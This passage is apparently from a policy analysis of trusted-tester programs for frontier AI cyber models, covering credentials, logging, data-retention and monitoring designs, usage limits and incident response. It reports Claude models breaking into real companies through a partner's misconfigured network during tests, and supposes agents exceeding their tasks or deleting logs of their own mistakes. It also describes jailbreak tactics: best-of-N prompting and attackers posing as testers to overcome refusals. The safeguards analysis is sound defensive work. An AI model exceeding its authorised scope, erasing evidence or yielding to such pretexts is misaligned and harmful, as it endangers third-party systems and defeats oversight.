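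Shortening a credential's lifetime helps less if the tester notices the theft and disables the credential. If the tester does this at time D after the theft, and D is shorter than the credential's lifetime L, the average exposure is D − D²/(2L). When D is two days, that is 47.9 hours for a one-year key and 41.1 hours for a seven-day key. A seven-day limit therefore helps mainly with thefts that nobody notices for a week or more. A one-hour token still limits the thief to 30 minutes on average, because it expires long before the tester reacts.

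Some thefts are tied to a particular point in a key's life. A key found in a year-old backup has probably expired under any of the shorter limits, while a key stolen on its first day stays valid for nearly the full limit.

Short token lifetimes also don't stop an intruder who controls the machine that requests the tokens. That person can take a new one every hour until the tester finds and removes the intruder. Even half an hour may be enough for a thief who has prepared a list of requests and sends them all at once. An IP allowlist complements short lifetimes well because it makes a copied token useless outside the tester's network, even before the token expires.

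### Contractors and suppliers

Everyone an organization adds to its CVP access must meet the tier's security requirements. A freelancer on a red team therefore can't use a personal laptop, and the company would have to lend one. This rule seems right, since a stolen laptop would expose the same access whether its user was a freelancer or an employee.

The published conditions cover testers but not the developer's own vendors, and the April case involved a vendor. Citizen Digital's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026) notes that a small number of vendors help Anthropic with model development, so some of their staff may be able to reach a model before any tester does. Anthropic could hold these vendors to the conditions of its strictest tier and say so publicly. The CMS memo is a partial precedent because it covers sign-in for contractors and external users as well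 as employees, and CMS expects to update contract language where necessary.

A second group of incidents also started in a supplier's systems. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that a misconfiguration involving Anthropic's testing partner Irregular left a route to the open internet, which Claude models used to break into real companies. Anthropic had again relied on another company's setup without checking it well enough, although nobody stole a credential. It promised to check partner-run infrastructure more rigorously, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security.

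Intruders can also get in through ordinary business software. Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026) reports that intruders reached some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in October through a flaw in a third-party product. Anthropic said that the intruders did not reach customers' prompts, source code or the models. A tester faces the same risk, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a condition about the other software that a tester uses. A good condition would be hard to write because every company depends on dozens of products that it can't inspect. A developer can probably ask no more than that the tester keep the model in a separate workspace that few other tools can reach.

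### The burden on small teams

Some of these conditions are cheap for the four-person testing firm. Two hardware keys for each person would cost a few hundred dollars in total. WIF doesn't require a dedicated server, since a small team can use GitHub's identity system for automated jobs. Company-domain accounts cost a few dollars a month.

Losing API keys may be more disruptive. Anthropic's *Authentication* recommends keys for scripts, prototypes and work on a local machine, which make up much of a small security team's work. These teams will have to move their scripts to a system that can issue signed statements, or do the work while signed in as a person. Anthropic advises Defense Access users to switch before December 15.

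Devices are likely to be the largest expense, because staff at a small firm often work on laptops they own. Outbound controls and a fixed internet address are also harder to set up for four people working from home than for a bank with a network team, though a shared VPN (a private connection through a single server) can provide both. Background checks are affordable, but if two founders run the firm, each has to vet the other, and neither is likely to report a problem to Anthropic. An outside screening company would be better, and Anthropic could require one for firms below a certain size.

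On a Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user, including the bookkeeper, so a thief could reach the less restricted model through any of the firm's accounts. Moving to the Console or an Enterprise plan lets the firm limit access to the people who need it. Anthropic could also let Team plans exclude users, which would help small firms more than relaxing any of the security conditions.

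## What must be logged, and who may read the logs?

Secure accounts keep out many intruders, but they don't stop a rogue insider or an AI agent that goes beyond its task. Detecting those requires logs, which both the developer and the trusted tester can keep. The developer can log the tester's prompts and the model's outputs. The tester can log who used the model, on which system, under whose authorization, and what its agents did next.

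Suppose someone breaks into a hospital's patient database on the same evening that a testing firm is using a dangerous-capability model. The developer's log shows that the firm's account requested an exploit for that kind of database at 9:14 p.m., but not whether anyone ran it, or where. The firm's log shows a connection to the hospital at 9:20, but without the prompts, nobody can tell whether a person or a model chose the commands. An investigator needs both logs and a way to match their entries, such as a shared request number.

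### What each record should contain

The 2024 revision of NIST SP 800-171, the security standard for US defense contractors, lists what an audit record must include: the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the people or systems involved. NIST wrote the list for ordinary computer systems, but it suits AI models fairly well.

| Field | Developer's record | Tester's record |
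|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Prompt, output, any command the model asked to run | Commands that actually ran, files and settings they changed |
| Time | Time of each request | Time of each action, from a synchronized clock |
| Place | Model version and workspace | Target system and its address |
| Source | Internet address and credential | Machine or service account |
| Outcome | Completed, blocked or flagged | Whether the action worked and what data it reached |
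| Identity | Customer account | Named person, including whoever started an agent |
| Authorization | At most, what the user claimed | Who approved the test, for which systems and dates |

The authorization row is an addition to NIST's list. Most office software doesn't need it, but in dual-use work the owner's permission is often the only difference between a test and an attack.

The identity row is easy to get wrong. If six people start agents through one service account, the log will show only the service account. The older version of the standard, which defense contractors still follow, requires an organization to be able to trace each action to an individual user, and testers should have to meet the same requirement. Testers also need to keep the log where their agents can't change it. Otherwise, an agent with administrator rights could delete the evidence of its own mistake, perhaps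 unintentionally while freeing up disk space.

Anthropic's conditions cover the developer's records in much more detail than the tester's. Red Team applicants attest to six security controls, none of which is a log of what people and agents did. Adding one would take most security teams little extra work, since they already take notes for their reports to clients.

A developer could check this condition without an audit by picking a few recent requests at random, sending the tester the request numbers and times, and asking for the matching log entries within a day. Two reviewers would nearly always agree on whether the tester had produced a name, a target and an authorization for each request. The developer wouldn't need to see the prompts, so the check would also work for customers whose content the developer never keeps. It could also reveal problems the tester had missed, because a missing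 authorization might be an honest mistake or a sign of an insider's private project.

### Why judging requests singly misses some misuse

A safeguard classifier that examines a single request has no information about earlier ones. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A defender might ask either question, but together they could be preparation for an attack.

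A developer that discards each request also loses evidence of repeated attempts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who sent 300 would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Viewed alone, each failed attempt would look like the blocked requests that honest defenders routinely produce.

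In a hypothetical campaign against a regional bank, an attacker sends 40 harmless-looking requests, five from each of eight accounts, over 21 days, or fewer than two a day. The attacker uses one account to ask how a remote-access product checks passwords, another to ask for an explanation of a recent patch to the same product, and a third to ask which events the bank's monitoring software records by default.

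A calculation shows how much the view matters. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and an attacker is 1.5 times as likely as an honest user to make each of these requests. If the requests are independent evidence, the odds that a user who has made n of them is an attacker are the starting odds multiplied by 1.5ⁿ.

| View | Requests | What a reviewer would notice | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
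| Single request | 1 | An ordinary technical question | 0.015% |
| One account over 21 days | 5 | Some interest in remote access | 0.08% |
| All eight accounts in a pooled 30-day window | 40 | The steps of a break-in at one bank | 99.9% |

The last figure is unrealistic because requests are rarely independent. An honest researcher who asks about a product's passwords is likely to ask about its patches too. If the 40 requests provided only as much evidence as ten independent ones, the chance of an attack would be about 0.6%. That would justify human review, but not a ban.

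The monitoring software also has to link the eight accounts. Among 1,000 accounts there are about 24 quintillion possible groups of eight, and searching them all could turn up many innocent groups that look just as suspicious by chance. The software needs a connection between the accounts, such as a shared internet address or payment card, reused code, or the name of the bank. A careful attacker can avoid most of these.

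The whole campaign fits into a 30-day window, but if the attacker spread the same 40 requests over 60 days, the window would contain only about 20. On the same generous assumptions, the estimated chance of an attack would then be 25%. And if nothing raised a flag and the bank reported a break-in on day 40, the developer would already have deleted about 19 of the original requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argues for keeping data for a meaningful period but doesn't claim that the period must be 30 days. Thirty days seems a reasonable compromise, though a patient attacker could wait it out.

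Real attackers split up their work. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), Anthropic reported in September that an AI agent used in an operation against roughly 50 organizations handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models covered by this rule, including Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5, and the 5.2 versions added in November. The rule applies on every cloud platform. It mainly affected businesses that had zero data retention (ZDR), since Anthropic was already keeping other customers' data. A business can turn retention on for one workspace and keep ZDR in the rest, where it can use only models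 outside the list.

Automated systems examine the stored data. By default, no Anthropic employee can read it. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after it has been flagged. Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. It deletes the stored data automatically after 30 days unless its systems have flagged the content or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

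In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular and that the company could lose business, especially if competitors didn't do the same. But it called retention essential for detecting attacks that span many requests.

The strongest objections came from regulated businesses. A bank that lets a new supplier store sensitive data may have to notify customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also mentions rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. A law firm's own security staff may be cleared to read a client's file when an Anthropic reviewer isn't. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that storage by the provider is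 awkward to approve under European data protection law.

Most of these businesses accepted that somebody should look for misuse. They objected to Anthropic storing the data and to its staff reading it.

### Leaving the content with the customer

OpenAI made its counteroffer on August 19 in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which previewed Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests while the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. When the software finds a risk, it sends the customer a full alert but gives OpenAI only the category and severity, which OpenAI uses to decide whether to restrict the account. A customer who disputes the decision can share the content in an appeal.

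Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1. It works in roughly five steps:

1. After each request, the system encrypts the prompt, the output and related records and writes them to the customer's cloud storage. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that these records can include the model's reasoning.
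2. The system promptly deletes its temporary copies.
3. Monitoring software reads the stored records and looks for patterns. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, describes occasional 15-minute scans by Anthropic software that the cloud provider runs.
4. If the software finds something suspicious, it creates a "Safety Case" with the type of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or outputs.
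5. The customer's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

Under EFS, "zero retention" means that Anthropic doesn't keep the data, but the customer still has to. Metz gives the retention period as 30 days, while CoinTurk's *Anthropic’ten iki yeni adım* gives it as up to 28 days.

| Design | Who stores content | Who holds the keys | Who sees an alert | Who can act |
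|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional ZDR | Nobody, after processing | Nobody | Developer, about single requests only | Developer |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The same, unless an eligible customer adds its own | Anthropic, whose approved reviewers can read flagged content | Anthropic |
| Private Safety Processing | Customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | Customer | Customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity | OpenAI can restrict access; customer can investigate and appeal |
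| EFS | Customer | Customer | Customer; Anthropic also gets an alert without content | Customer investigates; Anthropic can suspend service |

A campaign that uses several customers' accounts may be harder to catch when each customer stores its own records. If the eight accounts in the example belong to eight companies rather than one, the software has to compare eight separate stores to see all 40 requests. Both developers promise to look for patterns across requests, and Anthropic specifically mentions accounts, but neither explains in its announcement whether the software can combine different customers' data. The trusted-tester programs do make such a campaign harder to start, since the attacker would need eight approved organizations or stolen credentials from each.

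### How far the rollouts had got

Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23, after Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe had tried it privately. It was available through Anthropic's platform, Amazon and Google, and was due to come to Microsoft's Foundry later. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the safeguards, so the data never leaves that provider's environment. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

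Exame reports that, on Anthropic's platform, the beta covers requests through the Messages API, the standard way for a program to send prompts. It doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch job results, or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic hosts the agent. A red team that wants all its content in its own storage would have to run its agents itself.

OpenAI's early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to The Next Web. Private Safety Processing began rolling out in September, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for the same month. The Russian report, from November 28, doesn't mention one, and neither does IT之家's Chinese report on the same group of products from two days earlier, *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*.

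The paper matters because the software has to decrypt content to scan it. OpenAI's promise therefore depends on what stops an employee from decrypting content the same way, or from changing the software so that it reports more than a category. The August announcement doesn't explain this. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted at the time that OpenAI had also given little detail about how it would handle false alarms. Customers who have to satisfy a regulator will need more detail than the announcement gives.

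### Can a customer be trusted to review itself?

If only the customer can read the flagged content, a dishonest customer would be investigating itself, and an intruder who has taken over the security team's accounts could close every alert. This is the main objection to both designs, and how serious it is depends on who is misusing the access.

| Source of the misuse | Is the customer's own review likely to catch it? |
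|---|---|
| Outsider with a stolen key | Yes, because staff know which work is theirs |
| Agent that exceeds its task | Yes, though the team may be tempted to keep quiet about it |
| Rogue insider | Yes, unless the insider reviews the alerts |
| Intruder who controls the security team's accounts | No |
| Dishonest organization | No |

The customer is probably better placed than the developer to spot the use of a stolen key in the logs. An Anthropic employee who reads a request for an exploit against a payroll system can't easily tell whether it is part of a test the customer planned, but the customer's security lead can check the schedule. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen or misappropriated business credentials.

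Someone still has to read the alerts, and the Pentagon's auditors found that some contractors neglected such reviews. A large bank can assign the work to staff who already monitor insider risk, but at a four-person testing firm, the reviewer may well be the person who caused the alert.

The developers keep some control over enforcement. OpenAI decides whether to restrict an account, based on the category and severity. Anthropic's September announcement emphasized that flags go directly to the customer, but by the November launch Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic would get an alert as well. CoinTurk reports that Anthropic can suspend service if a customer doesn't respond to an alert within seven days, and that withdrawing the monitoring software's access to the stored records can shut off the API. Safeguard classifiers still check each request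 as it arrives.

But a customer can still lie in response to an alert. Without the content, the developer has to judge the response from the alert's category and whatever else it knows about the account. That may be enough for an ordinary business, since something is clearly wrong if a furniture retailer's account triggers an alert for developing exploits. However, an approved red team triggers the same alert by doing its job, and both an honest and a dishonest team would reply that it was an authorized test. Alerts without content are therefore least informative about the customers with the most permissive access.

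Anthropic could also shorten the seven-day deadline for the upper tiers, perhaps to one working day, because these organizations are supposed to have security staff.

A developer could make lying harder by requiring testers to hand over, on request, both the client's authorization and the transcript that triggered a serious alert. OpenAI currently lets customers decide whether to share this material. If the material is too sensitive for the developer to see, an outside reviewer with suitable clearance could read it and report only whether the authorization covered the work. This would cost more, but only a few alerts should need it.

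The developer would also need to know that the transcript was genuine. It could keep a cryptographic hash of each encrypted record, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record. A hash with no matching record would show that the customer had edited or deleted one. A typical hash is 32 bytes, so hashes for a million requests would fit in 32 megabytes, and they would reveal nothing about the prompts. Neither company's announcement mentions this kind of check. EFS may make selective editing difficult anyway, because Exame reports that the customer's own staff can't directly read the protected records. Those staff may need their own copy of the prompts to investigate an alert, which is another reason for testers to keep good logs.

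### The case for keeping the developer's staff out

The privacy argument is especially strong for security testers. Their prompts and outputs can contain details of unfixed flaws in clients' systems, along with working exploits. Thirty days of this material from many testing firms would be very valuable to an intruder, who could use it without access to the model. Keeping each firm's material in its own storage account means that one break-in exposes less, although some of those accounts will be less secure than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

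Courts can also demand data that a company has kept. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* cites the New York Times' copyright lawsuit, in which a court compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. Anthropic's log of who opened each conversation may deter a curious employee, but it doesn't protect against a court order. A court could still demand data stored in the customer's account, but the customer would receive the demand and could contest it.

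Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that developers can have strong safeguards without making human access routine. Tetali has a stake in the argument as the leader of the OpenAI team that builds privacy infrastructure, but the technology exists. In confidential computing, a processor runs software in an isolated area that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. Through remote attestation, the processor signs a statement of exactly which software is running there. A customer can check the signature before releasing a key, and refuse if someone has changed the software. In monitoring, this could let a customer confirm that the scanner reports only a category.

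Tetali also lists open problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. A developer needs to improve its scanner whenever attackers find a way around it, but every update changes the attestation, and somebody has to confirm that the new version still reveals nothing extra. Attackers can keep exploiting the old version until customers approve the new one, but if customers approve updates automatically, the attestation protects them much less.

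*private ai clouds are the future of inference* points out that confidential computing gives a weaker guarantee than end-to-end encryption, because users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse monitoring itself.

OpenAI is going further with Private Inference, which it began testing with a few customers in late November. This would hide prompts and outputs from OpenAI even while the model is processing them. Any safeguard that needs to read the content would also have to run inside the isolated area. IT之家 reported that OpenAI had not disclosed how the system works, who was testing it or when it would launch.

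### Testers who are exempt from retention

Some testers, such as exempt Amazon Bedrock customers, can use the CVP without its default data retention and human review. Neither of Anthropic's two help pages on retention explains what a tester must show to get an exemption.

Those pages describe a temporary arrangement for businesses whose privacy or regulatory duties make retention difficult. Until they can move to EFS, eligible customers may use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with ZDR for internal business applications. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts them, or they can request the arrangement through a form. The safeguard classifiers and usage rules still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement, including for misuse.

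This is of limited use to a trusted tester. The list doesn't include the Mythos models, which are a large part of what the CVP offers. The phrase "internal business applications" also seems to exclude a testing firm's work for clients. A bank's red team is more likely to qualify, but only for its use of Fable.

EFS could eventually replace most exemptions, because it keeps a record that the software can scan. Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. A red team could in principle store its own data and still let Anthropic's reviewers see flagged content, which would meet the CVP's default for human review. A team that chose fully automated review would presumably still need an exemption.

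Eligible OpenAI customers can use the company's most advanced models with ZDR, according to Metz. The August announcement doesn't mention Daybreak or GPT-6 Cyber, so an organization with Daybreak Red should get written confirmation that its ZDR agreement covers that model before sending it a client's data. Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps images that it flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them.

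When a tester is exempt, the developer has no record of the content, so the tester's logs are the only detailed record. It would make sense to ask more of exempt testers, such as keeping their logs for a year on a system the red team can't edit and producing entries on request. Otherwise, if a hospital discovered a break-in after three months, nobody could tell it what the model had been asked to do.

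## What limits on use remain after approval?

Besides keeping logs, developers limit what approved testers may do. Software can enforce some of these limits, but others depend on testers keeping to a contract.

| Limit | What software can enforce | What depends on the tester's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Banned activities | Classifiers block the requests they recognize | Not hiding a banned purpose |
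| Only authorized targets | Very little | Almost everything |
| No customer use without approval | Which workspace has access | Whose work goes through it |
| No resale | Blocks on accounts with suspicious traffic | Not passing on small amounts of access |
| User caps | The number of accounts | One person per account |
| Dedicated workspaces | No access in the default workspace | Which work the team does there |
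| Reduced safeguards off at first | The starting setting | Using them only when needed |

### Activities banned in every tier

Anthropic prohibits some activities in all three CVP tiers, including mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent. Even a team with Specialized Access and a power company's permission can't use the model to damage a generator.

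A few of these activities have legitimate uses. For example, companies sometimes flood their own websites with traffic to see how much the sites can handle. Ordinary load-testing tools already do this, so defenders lose little from the ban.

Safeguard classifiers enforce the bans, and they work best when the purpose of a request is clear. The rule on stated malicious intent stops only people who state their intent. In its discussion of biology, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) observes that open malice often indicates an unsophisticated actor, because skilled actors make their requests look beneficial. Extortion is also hard to block, because a classifier may recognize a ransom note but not the purpose of the exploit that came before it.

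Classifiers also miss obvious cases, such as the ransomware that Helton got Claude to write after approval.

OpenAI's main ban is in its Cyber Abuse Policy, which it requires Daybreak users to accept. The ban covers dual-use work done "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization", so running the same exploit against the same server could become a violation when the owner's permission ends.

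### Permission to test

Professional testers usually get permission in writing before they start. A good permission document covers:

- the systems to test, by name or internet address, and any that are off limits
- the start and end dates, and sometimes the hours
- the permitted techniques, such as whether testers may try to trick employees
- how to handle any private data the testers reach
- whom to call if something breaks, and who can stop the test
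- the name and signature of someone with authority over the systems

The signature is the easiest part to get wrong. A marketing manager may order a test of the company's website without the authority to approve it. If the site runs on another company's servers, that company may have to agree too.

A model can rarely confirm any of this, because it has to work from the text the user supplies, and a forged permission letter can read exactly like a genuine one. A genuine letter may have expired, or the client may have withdrawn it. Internet addresses aren't reliable evidence either. Cloud providers reassign them, so an address the client had last month may now belong to a stranger.

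The developer has more options, since its staff can ask for the document and call the person who signed it. But a busy firm may test dozens of clients a year, often under contracts that keep the clients' names confidential. Checking every job for thousands of testers would take a large staff, and the delay would seriously hinder a team responding to a break-in.

Developers therefore rely mostly on promises. Anthropic, for example, asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that they have advance approval. Its help page doesn't list the same confirmation for testing firms, which spend most of their time on other people's systems. Anthropic could add it with one line on the application form.

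For public websites, a developer could borrow a method from the companies that issue website security certificates. It would give the tester a random code for the client to publish on the site, and software could then block attacks on any site without a valid code. This would show that someone in control of the site had cooperated, though not that they had the authority to do so. An attacker who had already broken into the site could also publish the code, and the method wouldn't work on internal networks that the developer can't reach. The check would still make it harder to use an approved account against a new target.

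### Customers and resale

Under the CVP, participants can be removed for serving customers without the separate approval for client work. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. This seems sensible, since a customer who can prompt the model has much the same power as a tester but hasn't gone through the checks.

OpenAI is stricter and bans resale, embedding Daybreak in a product, and "proxying", which means passing other people's requests through an approved account. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* also rules out security services offered to outside clients. A testing firm could have its client's permission to test a system but not OpenAI's permission to use Daybreak for the job. OpenAI directs companies with customer-facing work to a separate Daybreak Partner Program. The four-person firm should ask about that program before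 applying, because all its work is for clients.

A company can easily blur the line between internal and customer use. When Cycode, a software security company, joined the earlier version of the CVP, it announced that verified access would strengthen its platform, which scans and fixes customers' code. Under the October rules, a new applicant with a similar product would have to register it separately. Anthropic lets existing members keep their old terms for the models they already use.

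Developers can confine reduced safeguards to one workspace, so customer requests sent through any other workspace still get the ordinary safeguards. But developers can't tell from a request whether an employee wrote it or copied it from a customer's e-mail.

Large-scale resale is easier to spot. Anthropic looks for account data that connects users to known reseller networks, and can require suspected resellers to verify their identity. One reseller account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A tester who occasionally runs a request for a friend would not leave that pattern.

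### Caps, workspaces and switches

The CVP has caps of 75 users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. Every administrator of an organization counts toward these caps, which gives large companies a reason to have fewer administrators. Anthropic's software can count accounts but not how many people share each one.

The rule that an organization may add only members of its named team is harder to enforce than the cap, because in its instructions Anthropic doesn't ask in-house teams for a list of members. Anthropic could notice that a team of 12 had become a team of 70. But if a bank added one employee from another department, Anthropic would have no list to check the name against. Anthropic could fix this with little effort by asking for a list.

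Limiting the number of users also doesn't limit how much each one uses the model. One tester can run dozens of AI agents at once, so a cap of 25 users might still allow very heavy use. A separate limit on requests or spending would help, especially against a thief trying to use a stolen account as fast as possible.

Neither company lets customers turn on reduced safeguards in the default workspace or project, where old scripts and forgotten keys tend to accumulate, so a thief who copies a key from there gets the ordinary model. Approval doesn't carry over between accounts either. An Anthropic approval e-mail from September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), names a single organization and tells teams that use several to apply for each one.

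After OpenAI grants approval, an owner must still turn Daybreak on for particular users or projects, and someone who owns only the project can't do it. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users who sign in through ChatGPT must also switch Daybreak on themselves before making a request. A tester can therefore write ordinary code under ordinary safeguards and reduce them only for security work. The switch protects well against accidents, such as an agent using a permissive model for a routine task, but an intruder who controls an approved account can turn it on.

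### Attackers who posed as testers

Developers' threat reports show that attackers often claim to be doing legitimate security work, so an unsupported claim is little reason to trust a user. Neither Anthropic nor Google identifies the attackers below as approved testers, so these cases provide little evidence about how often testers misuse their access.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be running defensive tests. They targeted about 30 organizations, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but only after the group had launched its campaign. Anthropic then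 spent ten days determining the operation's extent and banned accounts as it found them.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes how Google's Gemini model declined a China-linked attacker's request, then helped after the attacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition. Google points out that the competition questions would have been harmless from a real competitor. An Iranian group similarly posed as students with a university project. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group that presented its search for flaws in router software as a security audit. Others automated the creation of accounts, which gave them a supply of free trials and replacement accounts.

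OpenAI had the same difficulty with a Korean-language malware operation it reported in October 2025. Many of the requests were for ordinary programming help that would have been legitimate from someone else. OpenAI disabled the accounts and found no evidence that its models had given the group new capabilities.

Some attackers didn't need a cover story because they used a real customer's access or created false accounts in bulk. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes these cases:

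| Who | Means of access | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| A lone hacktivist | Stolen API keys | A month, with access gained to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | A victim's stolen API key | About three weeks |
| The platform behind the chikungunya requests | Resellers and false accounts | Back within days of a ban in May 2026 |
| Alibaba, which was copying Claude's abilities | Nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts | Moved quickly to a second group of accounts after a ban |

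Some attackers could supply genuine evidence of security experience, which is a problem for programs that rely on credentials. The report describes a ShinyHunters affiliate who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the affiliate had broken into and extorted. Those payments would look like honest work on an application for Defense Access. The report also describes a separate Chinese-speaking group in which one operator had been an intern at a security company.

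Attackers also seek out restricted models. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all without success, and attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models from December 2025 to August 2026, the period the report covers. This is encouraging, but far fewer people could use Mythos then than after the October expansion, and Anthropic can report only the activity it detected.

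The total amount of misuse is unknown. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it included only those with enough detail to analyze. It found these accounts using automated safeguards and human investigators.

### Why a flag should open a review

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program has 20,000 approved users, 10 of whom are malicious. A monitor that catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others would flag 9 malicious users and about 100 legitimate ones. Any monitor with similar error rates will flag mostly legitimate users when malicious users are this rare.

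| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious users | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Honest users | 19,990 | About 100 | About 19,890 |

Only 9 of the roughly 109 flagged users are malicious. The monitor wrongly flags just 0.5% of honest users, but there are so many of them that the false flags outnumber the correct ones. If every flag ended a user's access, the program would remove about 11 honest testers for each attacker.

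The flag is still very useful. A flagged user has about an 8% chance of being malicious, more than 160 times the 0.05% chance before the flag. That easily justifies having someone look at the account.

More generally, if a share p of users is malicious, and the monitor flags a share s of malicious users and a share f of honest ones, the chance that a flagged user is malicious is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). Lowering f from 0.5% to 0.05% would reduce the number of false flags to about 10, and nearly half of the flagged users would be malicious. If only one user in the program were malicious, less than 1% of the original monitor's flags would be correct.

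If the monitor flagged honest users at random each month, it would flag about 1,170 different ones over a year. In practice, it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, because a red team's normal work looks the most like an attack. Automatically removing flagged users would then exclude many of the testers the upper tiers are meant for.

A reviewer could start by asking for the written permission and comparing its targets and dates with the flagged activity. An honest tester should have the document ready. If the flag suggests an attack in progress, pausing access first would be reasonable, provided a person reviews the case soon afterwards. This approach fits the CVP's default requirement for human review of automated flags.

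### Blocks on permitted work

Approved users can still be blocked by mistake. Anthropic warns testers that they may still meet refusals and classifier blocks on work their tier allows, while it tries to reduce these errors. OpenAI similarly warns that, even for Daybreak Red, safeguards may still stop a request that seems offensive or too ambiguous to complete safely.

Testers can find it hard to tell why a request failed. OpenAI's onboarding guide suggests testing new access by asking the model for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites, and running it only on the tester's own machine. The model may build the exploit and show that it fails against the patched version, or it may refuse and offer a defensive check instead. According to the guide, a refusal could result from a wrong setting, an outdated key or an actual limit on what OpenAI allows.

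Approved users can lose access for reasons unrelated to their requests. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one such user reported that access had worked perfectly until it disappeared on August 19.

Testers can ask OpenAI's support staff to review a mistaken block by sending a short description of the task. OpenAI tells them to leave out exploit targets and third parties' confidential data unless it specifically asks for them. This protects clients, but the first person to review the request may not see the permission that would settle it.

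Rewording a blocked request until it gets through is a bad option because OpenAI prohibits circumventing its safeguards, and repeated attempts with slight changes look like the behavior that monitors are built to catch.

Neither company's help pages give the share of permitted requests that safeguards still block after approval. Publishing that figure for each tier would help a security team decide whether to rely on the model during an emergency, when the team can't wait for an appeal.

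## What must a tester do when something goes wrong?

A tester can follow every limit on use and still have a key stolen, hire someone untrustworthy or start an agent that goes outside its task. The first few hours after such an incident matter a lot, because the model works fast and the people at risk may never have heard of the tester.

### Four kinds of incident

| Incident | What has happened | What to stop first | Who needs to know soonest |
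|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised credential | An outsider can use a tester's key, session or account | The credential and all open sessions | The developer |
| Staff misuse | An approved person uses the model for an unapproved purpose | That person's access | The tester's management, the developer and the owner of any target |
| Vulnerability leak | Outsiders get details of unfixed flaws that the model found | Further copying | Whoever maintains the affected software |
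| Agent outside its task | An agent acts on systems or people the task didn't cover | The agent and anything it left running elsewhere | The owner of the affected system |

An incident can be hard to classify at first. The unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview in April involved a contractor employee's credentials, so it was either theft or staff misuse, depending on whether the employee lent them. The tester should revoke the credentials before working out which it was.

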